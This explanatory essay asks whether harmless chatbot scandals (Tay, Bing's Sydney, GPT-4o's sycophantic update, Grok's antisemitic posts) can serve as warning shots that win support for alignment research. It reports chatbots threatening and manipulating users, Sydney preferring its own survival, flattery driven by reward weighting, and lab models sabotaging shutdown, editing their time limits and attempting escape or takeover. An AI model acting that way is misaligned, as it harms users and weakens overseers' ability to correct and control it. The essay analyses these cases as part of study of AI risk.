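# Minor chatbot scandals as warning shots for alignment research

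## What is a warning shot, and can a chatbot scandal be one?

In February 2023, Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, asked Microsoft's new search chatbot what it knew about him. Its reply, quoted in The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, described him as "a threat to my security and privacy". The chatbot, codenamed Sydney internally, also wrote that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it "would probably choose my own", according to screenshots that Tangermann described in *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*.

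Nobody was harmed, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot. People who worry about more powerful AI systems disagree about whether episodes like this one help their cause. Some hope that a vivid failure will bring legitimacy, money and regulatory attention to AI safety research. An opinion piece at the time, The American Spectator's *Bing's New AI Assistant Went Rogue*, suggested that Bing might become the industry's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed the United States into spending heavily on science. Others fear that if a chatbot threatens a student, the world laughs, and the company controls the problem within days, the public will learn that misbehaving AI is funny, harmless and easy to fix. The same argument recurred in 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler.

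### Why alignment research looks for outside support

Both camps want to protect alignment research, which is work on making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. The difficulty with money and attention comes from that last case, because companies already have commercial reasons to fix the failures of today's chatbots. The blog Cold Takes lists some failures that a customer-service chatbot might show, such as giving false information about a product, giving instructions for something dangerous, refusing to answer perfectly good questions, and making offensive remarks that embarrass the developer. Customers complain about all of these, and a product team can see them.

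Alignment researchers worry most about failures that a product team cannot see yet. A system capable enough to recognize a test might behave well during the test and differently afterwards, and there would be nothing to complain about while it behaved well. Researchers also do not expect the danger to grow in proportion to the technology's capability. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, and such an AI may do nothing alarming at all.

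Advocates of alignment research have to ask funders, managers and legislators to pay now for protection against something that mostly has not happened. The field was also small. The American Spectator put the number of people working on AI safety worldwide at the time of the Bing episode at only 400. An event that showed outsiders a small version of the feared failure would help such a field a great deal, if outsiders recognized it as one.

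### From fire alarms to warning shots

The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, announced his essay on whether people would recognize a warning shot, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley gave students a questionnaire in groups of three and let the room fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. In later variations, students responded 75 percent of the time when alone and 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

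Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person keeps a calm face while checking the others, and sees only calm faces. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works by ending this mutual misreading, not by supplying better evidence. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire than a ringing bell, but when the bell rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so a person can walk out without embarrassment.

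He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, will have no such bell. There will be signs that it is approaching, but people will always be able to dispute what they mean. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers learned both that AI had progressed and that chess was easier than they had thought, and no one could prove which lesson was larger. Expert predictions can't replace the bell either. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

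Yudkowsky was writing about how people would know that AGI was near, which is a question about capability, whereas a chatbot that threatens its users raises a question about conduct. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes fire alarms from warning shots. Its typical fire alarm is an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if everyone had agreed beforehand on what that would mean, and its typical warning shot is an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory. The same social mechanism applies to both, though. Somebody who reads about a threatening chatbot while everyone else is joking about it is in much the same position as the student beside the two actors. A reader commented on Yudkowsky's essay that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drilled them to, which would mean that the response depends on preparation as much as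 on the signal.

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the first use of the phrase, in 2019. A year later, Kokotajlo (2020) proposed a criterion for warning shots on LessWrong, a web forum used by many people in the field. *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* asked for events that would make a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. Its example was an AI system about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets only as far as North Korea before somebody stops it.

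Kokotajlo set a high bar for a warning shot by requiring that it change the minds of more than half of the people who were then skeptical or dismissive of the risk. He doubted that this would happen. An AI system would have to be capable enough to do frightening damage but not so capable that an attempted takeover would succeed. That range looked very narrow to him, and he thought a system within it would probably realize that it could not yet succeed and wait.

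One respondent in the thread thought the bar was too high to be useful. The respondent wrote in the spring of 2020 that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning shot for existential risk from pandemics, and that perhaps nothing ever would for any existential risk. The respondent expected a series of smaller failures instead: AI employees that embezzle, AI soldiers that desert, and AI assistants that threaten and manipulate their users. The respondent thought these periodic failures would show most people that there was a serious problem, but whether they amounted to a warning about takeover would depend "entirely on how much people are willing to generalize".

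Kokotajlo conceded that his definition had been unfair in looking only at single events. He replied that a series of minor ones that gradually convinced most skeptics would be just as good and was much more likely. He kept the worry behind the definition, that a skeptic can always treat an embezzling AI as one bad apple. Three years later, Sydney became a small, clumsy example of an assistant threatening its users, so the exchange now reads almost like a forecast of the dispute over chatbot scandals.

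Writers since then have defined the term in several ways. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves it for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes, and calls lesser events "warning signs". No chatbot scandal could meet this definition. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* requires only a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential disaster, so Sydney arguably qualifies. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a warning shot by the reaction to it, requiring that more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. The same post cites a study from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on what would persuade skeptics. The most persuasive development the study identified, which would be much stronger evidence than a rude chatbot, was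 an evaluation group finding an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even this would have raised the skeptics' estimate of doom only from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

In the dispute over scandals, a warning shot is an event that does limited harm and that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. This definition depends on the audience as well as the event, which is why the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, calls the term circular. Deciding whether Sydney was a warning shot therefore requires looking at what people concluded and did next, as well as at Sydney itself.

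### What counts as a minor scandal

A minor chatbot scandal is a widely publicized incident of chatbot misbehavior that causes no death or lasting physical or economic damage and that the developer contains within days. "Minor" describes only the damage. The underlying cause may be trivial or serious, and much of the dispute is about which it is.

Some well-known AI failures are too serious to fit the definition, including suicides that people have linked to chatbots and sexualized images that chatbots have generated of real people. Both have victims, which gives courts, legislators and journalists something to act on that Sydney's threats did not. If lawmakers respond to a death, that is poor evidence of the effect a harmless embarrassment can have.

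Laboratory tests also fall outside the definition, because a staged test is not a public failure. Researchers have built scenarios in which models blackmail their operators or try to escape from their servers, and these results may well be more informative about alignment than anything Sydney wrote. But no customer encountered the behavior, and a skeptic can object that the researchers set up the situation themselves. Writers who collect evidence of danger tend to group test results with public failures. 80,000 Hours' *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* (2025) lists Bing's manipulative and threatening replies alongside an OpenAI model that sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down and a model that tried to edit the code enforcing its own time limit. This grouping makes sense for someone asking whether AI systems are dangerous, but it makes it harder to tell what public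 embarrassment accomplishes.

The same fault can cause both minor and grave scandals, so scandals have to be sorted by their effects on people. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, can produce a week of mocking screenshots, but it can also feed the delusions of someone who is ill. The supplement from If Anyone Builds It describes sycophancy as an ongoing problem in August 2025, months after a series of high-profile cases that led to psychosis and suicide.

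### What the hopeful view needs

For a minor scandal to help alignment research, four things have to happen:

1. People notice the failure.
2. They read it as a sign of a general problem with AI systems.
3. They want somebody to do something about it.
4. The response reaches alignment research, and not only the symptom.

The main strength of chatbot scandals as warning shots is that people notice them. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), an essay whose writers want a halt to frontier AI development, grades possible disasters by whether they would be visceral, sudden, unexpected and clearly caused by AI, among other criteria. An AI-assisted pandemic does badly on clear AI causation, because investigators might never establish where the pathogen came from, let alone whether a model helped design it. A chatbot scandal is easy to attribute to AI because screenshots show the chatbot's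 output.

Generalizing from a scandal is harder, and Sydney's replies could be read in two ways from the start. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* described the behavior in its subheading as "a sign of worse to come". Another reader could reasonably conclude that Microsoft had rushed out a bad product, in which case the remedy is a better product and the problem has little to do with alignment.

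Even people who see a general problem may not want anything done, or may each wait for someone else to look worried first, as the students did. If they do demand action, the response may not affect alignment research. The easiest response to a misbehaving chatbot is a patch, a change that stops the visible misbehavior whether or not it removes the cause. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* similarly argues that a crisis gives governments a chance to make new policy, and that they often adopt whatever was ready and looked easy. Alignment research will probably benefit only if somebody has already drafted a funding program or a legal requirement.

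A determined politician might skip some of these steps. The supplement from If Anyone Builds It notes that the United States answered the attacks of September 11, 2001 by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. A small AI disaster could advance somebody's existing plan in the same way, whether or not the public drew the right conclusion. It would still have to be large enough to serve as an excuse, and strange chatbot screenshots probably wouldn't be.

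Because the hopeful view needs all four steps, it can fail even when each is fairly likely. If, purely for illustration, each step succeeds half the time once the one before it has, then one scandal in sixteen helps. If ten such scandals were independent, the chance that at least one helped would be 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48 percent. This is the basis for hoping that many small scandals can have the effect of a large one. But scandals are not independent. Earlier ones might make later ones more persuasive, because a pattern is harder to dismiss than a single incident. They might also make later ones boring, so that the tenth threatening chatbot gets less attention than the first.

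## What happened in the best-known scandals, and did the fixes hold?

If developers found the cause of each scandal within days and removed it for good, the public could reasonably treat the scandals as ordinary software bugs. That explanation would be harder to defend if similar behavior kept returning after each repair. Four cases are documented well enough to check: Microsoft's Tay in 2016, its Bing Chat in 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok in 2025.

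### What a developer can change

A modern chatbot is built around a language model, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The model uses these numbers to compute a reply from the text it is given. That text begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and also includes the conversation so far and anything the chatbot has looked up. Ordinary software around the model limits the length of conversations and deletes some replies. A developer can intervene at any of these points.

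| Fix | What the developer changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting use | How long people can talk to the chatbot, about what, or whether they can use it at all | The model, which can misbehave again when the limit loosens or when a user provokes it within the limit |
| Editing the system prompt | The standing instructions | Everything the model learned in training, which other text can still bring out |
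| Reverting to an older model | The trained model, which goes back to an earlier version | The training method and the tests that let the faulty version through, and any faults of the earlier version |
| Retraining | The trained model, which becomes a new version | Any flaw in how the developer scores good behavior, and any behavior that the new training did not reach |

The first two take hours and retraining can take months, so a company in the middle of a scandal starts with the quick ones.

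People disagree about how deeply even retraining changes a model. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good replies and penalizes it for bad ones. Connor Leahy, who runs the London AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME during the Bing episode that this puts "a nice little mask" on a system whose inner workings stay as alien as before, so an unexpected prompt can still expose them. Four scandals can't establish that claim, but it suggests a fair way to test any fix, by checking whether the behavior returns when circumstances change.

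### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit released the chatbot Tay on a Wednesday and had apologized for it by Friday, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Tay posted on Twitter in the style of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, 2016). Within hours, Tay was posting racist and political abuse. Some of these posts were phrases that users had asked it to repeat, but eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay later produced such remarks of its own.

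Microsoft blamed the users. Peter Lee, the head of its research division, wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, and that the company had prepared for many other kinds of abuse. His account is probably accurate about the trigger but less satisfying about the cause, since Microsoft had advertised a product that strangers could shape by talking to it.

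Microsoft took Tay offline, the most complete limit on use possible. A week later the company accidentally switched the account back on during testing, and Tay posted about smoking drugs in front of the police before Microsoft shut it off again. Nobody outside the company ever saw a repaired Tay, so we can't tell from this episode whether anyone knew how to repair it. Tay was also much simpler than the chatbots of the 2020s, which limits what we can learn about them from it. It is relevant mainly because nine years later another company's public chatbot also picked up extremism from the people it was replying to.

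### Sydney, February 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model, for a limited group of testers. According to the timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024), journalists were reporting by February 10 that users had made the chatbot reveal its confidential rules with a prompt injection, which is text written to override a developer's instructions. Marvin von Hagen was one of the people who published the rules, and the chatbot's threats to him referred to this. His LessWrong post, *Sydney (aka Bing) found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*, also quotes the chatbot as saying, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

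Others had similar encounters. TIME described a screen recording by the philosophy professor Seth Lazar in which the chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" and then deleted its messages. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) describes the chatbot's tirade to Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, about press coverage of its errors. The chatbot called him ugly, short and overweight, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

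In the most famous conversation, on the evening of Valentine's Day, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked with Bing's chatbot for more than two hours. He published the transcript in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). He first asked about the chatbot's name and rules and got cheerful, guarded answers. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that a person represses, and asked the chatbot to be as unfiltered as possible. The reply began with a disclaimer that this was only an experiment, then listed wishes to be free, powerful and alive. When he pressed further, the chatbot produced a message about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, which a safety filter replaced with an error notice.

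About an hour into the conversation, the chatbot told Roose that it was really Sydney and that it loved him. When he said he was happily married, it told him he wasn't. He later asked for help buying a rake, and it gave him sensible advice, then went back to saying it loved him.

The day after that conversation, Microsoft's blog series *The new Bing & Edge* reported that chats of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies outside its "designed tone". The company suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. It added that most users would never see this. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was more candid, telling Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had described dark desires or declared its love, only that models tend to drift further from reality the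 further a user leads them.

The company's account fits Roose's evening fairly well. Each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so one strange message affects the next, and after an hour of love talk the most fitting continuation is more love talk. Mirroring the user's tone explains less, because Roose was trying to change the subject and the chatbot kept returning to love. Long sessions also do little to explain the reply to von Hagen, which, according to TIME, came when he asked what the chatbot knew about him.

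The essay *Sydney (Microsoft Prometheus)* argues instead that the model had absorbed the Sydney identity during training and that Microsoft tried to suppress the name through the system prompt. If so, the prompt was masking a trained habit, and editing the prompt could not have removed it. This remains a plausible guess, because the writer relied on press reports rather than information from inside Microsoft.

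On Friday, February 17, Microsoft announced a fix in another *The new Bing & Edge* post. It limited conversations to 5 turns, each consisting of one question and one answer, and users to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new conversation, which cleared the earlier one from the model's input. Microsoft justified the cap by saying that most users found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The chatbot also began to decline many questions with an apology and a praying-hands emoji.

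Microsoft began loosening the cap within days, after users asked for longer conversations. The Bing team raised the limits to 6 turns a session and 60 a day and promised further increases, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*. The limit was 20 turns a session by mid-March and rose to 30 on June 1, as Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported. Within about a month, then, Microsoft was again allowing conversations longer than the 15 questions at which it had said problems arose, and by summer it was allowing twice that many.

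In the meantime, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, Microsoft had added tags that marked who had written what, because the model had sometimes failed to tell its own answers from search results and the user's questions. Like a new system prompt, the tags changed what the model read without changing the model itself. But they addressed a stated cause of the problem, which the cap on turns did not. The longer limits were therefore a real test of whether Microsoft had repaired anything, and no incident on the scale of Sydney followed that spring.

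A similar scandal followed a year later, after Microsoft had renamed its chatbot Copilot. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who said they had post-traumatic stress disorder and that emojis caused them extreme pain. Copilot used one, apologized, used three more and wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. When the data scientist Colin Fraser asked it about suicide, Copilot encouraged him to live, then suggested that he might have nothing to live for. Other users brought out a persona called SupremacyAGI, which demanded obedience. *Microsoft Copilot has alternate 'god-like' persona* quotes its reply to one of them, "You are a slave, and slaves do not question their masters".

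Microsoft said that users had crafted these prompts to get around its safety systems, called the SupremacyAGI episode "an exploit, not a feature", and strengthened its filters. Fraser disputed this explanation, saying there "wasn't anything particularly sneaky or tricky" about his question. Some of the other prompts were clearly provocations. But twelve months of engineering had not removed the chatbot's capacity for menacing replies, since strangers could still elicit them with a paragraph of text.

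Scott and another Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, argued that only public testing, not laboratory work, could have found Sydney. Willison points out that on November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India with access to a secret preview complained on a forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Public testing had therefore found the problem about eleven weeks before Sydney's launch, but this did not prevent the scandal.

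### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

The third case is the best documented, because OpenAI wrote a long postmortem. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and users soon posted screenshots in which it praised absurd business ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that, beyond flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts, which it acknowledged could raise concerns about mental health.

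The cause lay in training. To update a chat model, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a huge body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets.

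For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal presumably uses past ratings to predict how users would rate a new response. This is sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

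A small calculation shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. The numbers are invented. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

- honest reply: 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.3w

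The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below one third. Above that, the flattering reply scores higher, and training pushes the model toward flattery in every similar conversation, even if nobody prefers flattery. A small change in a weight can reverse the ranking, and so can several small changes together, even if each looked harmless when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes something like this happened, and it named changes to the model's memory of past chats and to the freshness of its data as possible contributors.

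OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy for several reasons. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none that could decide a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its safety evaluations focused on harm malicious users might do. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small share of users who got the new version with everyone else's, and those users liked it.

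The A/B test result should have carried little weight. The test counted thumbs-up ratings and usage, among other things, which was much the same evidence that had gone into the reward. A model that training has pushed toward pleasing users will do well on a test of whether users are pleased. The only warning came from staff who had spent time talking to the model, some of whom reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favorable test results and decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

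OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began reverting to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to change its core training techniques. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user metrics looked good.

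Reverting worked quickly because the company had a better version to restore. But the older version was also sycophantic to some degree, since OpenAI said its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". A rollback also doesn't settle what to do about user ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback", which implies that the remedy is a better balance. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, doubted that anyone understood how thumbs-up data could go wrong and thought it risky to include any.

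Later results were mixed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the rate of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. This is the clearest sign in the four cases that retraining reduced a behavior, though OpenAI ran the evaluation itself. Many users then complained that GPT-5 was cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October 2025, researchers led by Myra Cheng at Stanford reported that eleven leading models from several companies endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. OpenAI had withdrawn one bad update, but milder sycophancy was common across the industry, and some customers wanted it.

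### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok answers questions on X, Musk's social network, so its failures happen in public. In May 2025 it began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorization early on May 14, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company removed the instruction, began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

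Of these cases, this one is the closest to an easily patched failure. An instruction caused the behavior, and deleting the instruction ended it. But one person had been able to change what Grok told the public, and the new review procedure was meant to address that organizational weakness.

Eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had again changed Grok's instructions, adding a line to the published prompt that told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. xAI instead blamed a July 7 update that restored a set of old instructions, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduced in detail.

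According to that statement, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. That would put the shutdown at about 3 p.m. the next day, at least three hours after staff first noticed bad replies that morning. The engineers then ran ablations, removing instructions in various combinations to see which ones mattered, and identified three. The first was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the answer, and the third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to give an engaging reply and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. It removed the old code, reworked the system and published a new prompt.

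Ablation tests a cause by removing it, so it is better evidence than the other companies publicly offered for their explanations. It can show that the instructions were needed for the outburst, but not that they were enough to produce it. The three lines do not mention Jews or Hitler, and a person given the same instructions might have become rude. Grok went from bluntness and mimicry to Nazism, which suggests that its training had made that response easy to trigger. Czopek also concluded that training had probably played a part.

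xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, described the problem differently. Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler* quotes xAI's statement that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That same weekend, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". In the same post, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025), he promised that the next foundation model, the trained system on which Grok runs, would be much better. The two statements are compatible, because xAI was explaining why the outburst began on July 8, while Musk was complaining that it was hard to find instructions that would keep Grok away from both "woke" answers and MechaHitler. Musk's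 remark matters more for whether the fix would hold, since it amounts to admitting that editing the prompt could not solve part of the problem.

The fix did not hold for long. In mid-July xAI acknowledged that the newly released Grok 4 had sometimes called itself MechaHitler when users asked for its surname. Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web and found the jokes about its predecessor. xAI changed the prompt again. In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been built for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. That month it also told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on "adversarial prompting". A more serious scandal, over sexualized images of real people, followed in early 2026.

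These episodes had different immediate causes, and it would be unfair to call the surname replies a relapse into antisemitism. But the company repeatedly learned from the public how its chatbot responds to its instructions and sources. The May 2025 measures were a sensible response to an unauthorized edit. They did not prevent the July episode, in which the company itself had changed the instructions and nobody had foreseen the effects.

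### How much of this was easy to patch?

In all four cases the company stopped the worst behavior within days, but clearly removed the cause only in the Grok incident of May 2025. OpenAI could revert to an earlier version within a day because the fault was new. A company that finds a fault in every version it has trained has no sound version to revert to, which is roughly the situation with the milder sycophancy that Cheng and her colleagues measured. The fixes were also quick because these chatbots mostly produced words. As Roose pointed out, Bing could describe hacking into computers but could not do it, so Microsoft had nothing left to undo once it cut the conversation short.

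The scandals differed, but the companies explained them in similar ways. Tay repeated what users fed it. Microsoft thought that Bing was reflecting its users' tone, and OpenAI found that GPT-4o had learned to agree with people. Musk said in July 2025 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and, in effect, too eager to please. In each case the developer had built a system that follows the user's lead, which is most of what makes a chatbot useful, but had trouble making it stop at the right point. The next developer cannot learn where that point is from a patch to one product. This shared problem is the best argument that the scandals have something to do with alignment rather than being unrelated bugs.

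One weakness of this account is that the explanations come from companies with a reason to prefer them, since calling a chatbot too obliging puts part of the blame on whoever was talking to it. But Sydney was not at all obliging once Roose asked it to change the subject.

Recurrences are also easy to overcount. Mehdi told WHYY that the bad Bing conversations were "literally a handful" out of about a million tester previews. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. If each of them had one conversation a week and one in a million went wrong, there would be 500 alarming transcripts every week, any one of which could make the news. A new screenshot therefore proves that a company has not eliminated a behavior, but it is weak evidence about whether the behavior has become rarer. Finding that out requires measuring the rate before and after a fix, as OpenAI did for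 GPT-5. Microsoft's posts about Bing and xAI's statement about Grok did not include such a figure.

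## Why might a harmless failure win support for alignment research?

The companies contained all four scandals within days. People who hope such episodes help alignment research see this as an advantage, because a failure that frightens people but leaves them time to respond seems to them the best kind of warning. Their hope rests on several separate arguments, some stronger than others.

### An alarm while the off switch still works

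The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made an argument based on timing in *AI #1*, a roundup published in February 2023 while the Sydney story was still running. Under the heading "Hopium Floats" (slang for hope that works like a drug), he asked whether the affair might be the best case available.

He had feared that AI systems would seem to do what people asked until they became powerful enough to take control, and that many plausible plans for stopping them would fail at that point. People would see no reason to act until it was too late. Bing did not fit this pattern. It was capable enough to scare ordinary people, but it was also, in his words, "Mostly Harmless". Even if it had somehow begun hunting down its users, Microsoft could have shut it off by the usual means.

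Mowshowitz hoped that the people involved would learn how alien and unpredictable their systems already were and develop a "security mindset", roughly the habit of asking how a system could fail instead of whether it usually works. He hoped some of them would later go on to solve the harder problems. That would directly benefit alignment research, and there is a little evidence of it. A reader commented under *AI #1* that the Bing fiasco had prompted them to look deeper into AI safety, though they thought they would have come around eventually anyway.

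The argument partly answers Kokotajlo's 2020 doubt that any AI system would be strong enough to do frightening damage but too weak to succeed in a takeover. Sydney did no damage, but what it wrote frightened people, so a much weaker system than he had in mind can raise an alarm. However, what makes an early alarm safe also makes it less convincing. If Microsoft can switch a chatbot off at will, a skeptic can reply that the off switch works and will presumably keep working. To take Sydney as a warning, a person has to believe that later systems will be far more capable and that developers will control them no better, and screenshots of a chatbot from 2023 could not establish either.

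Mowshowitz also saw harm in the launch that frightened the public. ChatGPT and Bing were drawing enormous resources into AI development and pushing companies to race each other, which he expected to bring dangerous systems sooner and in a worse form. He worried too that other companies might notice how much attention Microsoft had won and ignore the complaints. Microsoft's share price gave them little reason for caution. By his figures, it fell from $272 to $258 in the worst days of the scandal but was still up 11 percent for the month, against 5 percent for a fund that tracks large American companies.

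### A threat that anyone can read

Most arguments for alignment research depend on a chain of reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. People can understand a screenshot of a chatbot threatening a student without any theory. Wide news coverage also helps, because people who see the screenshot everywhere know that everybody else has seen it too. In Yudkowsky's account, a fire alarm creates this same shared knowledge, which smoke alone does not provide.

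The forum post *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* tried to start a "respectability cascade", in which each person who voices alarm makes it less embarrassing for the next, until people with reputations to protect can join in. Its writer admitted that panicking while everyone else is calm risks one's status, but claimed to have no status to lose and volunteered to panic anyway.

Not all well-informed observers were alarmed, though. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, took his subtitle from the chatbot's line "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", and thought the product might be "one of the most hilariously inappropriate applications of AI" so far. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called his session with Sydney "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life", and compared coaxing Sydney out from behind Bing's rules to playing a video game.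 Both men knew about the chatbot's hostility. Surveys measure public opinion better than the reactions of two technology writers do, but these reactions show where the comparison with a fire bell fails. People who saw the Sydney screenshots knew that others had seen them, but not whether others had taken them as a sign of danger.

Screenshots are also easier to read than to interpret. Mowshowitz wanted people to be alarmed, but he discounted some of the most famous examples. He thought Sydney's dark wishes were a very good answer to Roose's question about its shadow self, because a model that predicts text gives the kind of answer the question calls for. He also advised readers not to take a chatbot's statements about its feelings too seriously.

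The screenshots that frighten people most are often the ones an informed skeptic can most easily explain away. Some of the unprovoked failures were less dramatic. When a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and wrote, "You have not been a good user." This exchange is much funnier than a fantasy about nuclear codes, but it is better evidence that Microsoft did not control its product, because nobody had asked the chatbot to play a villain.

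### Practice while the stakes are low

Learning from small failures is an official strategy at OpenAI, which calls it iterative deployment. The company releases a system, observes how people use it and how it fails, and applies the lessons to the next one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in the same month as the Sydney scandal, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand and regulate the technology, and lets people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". The company hoped to avoid situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. If this is correct, a chatbot that threatens people in 2023 is a chance to learn from a failure that does little harm.

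The strategy depends on the claim that AI progresses continuously, with each system similar enough to the next that developers can make the next one safer by studying the current one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* took this view in 2025 and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had previously expected AGI to come as a sudden leap. In that case, developers could learn little from earlier systems and could rehearse only by treating weak ones with exaggerated caution, which OpenAI gave as the reason it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. It also conceded that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, and that it might restrict a riskier system to trusted users.

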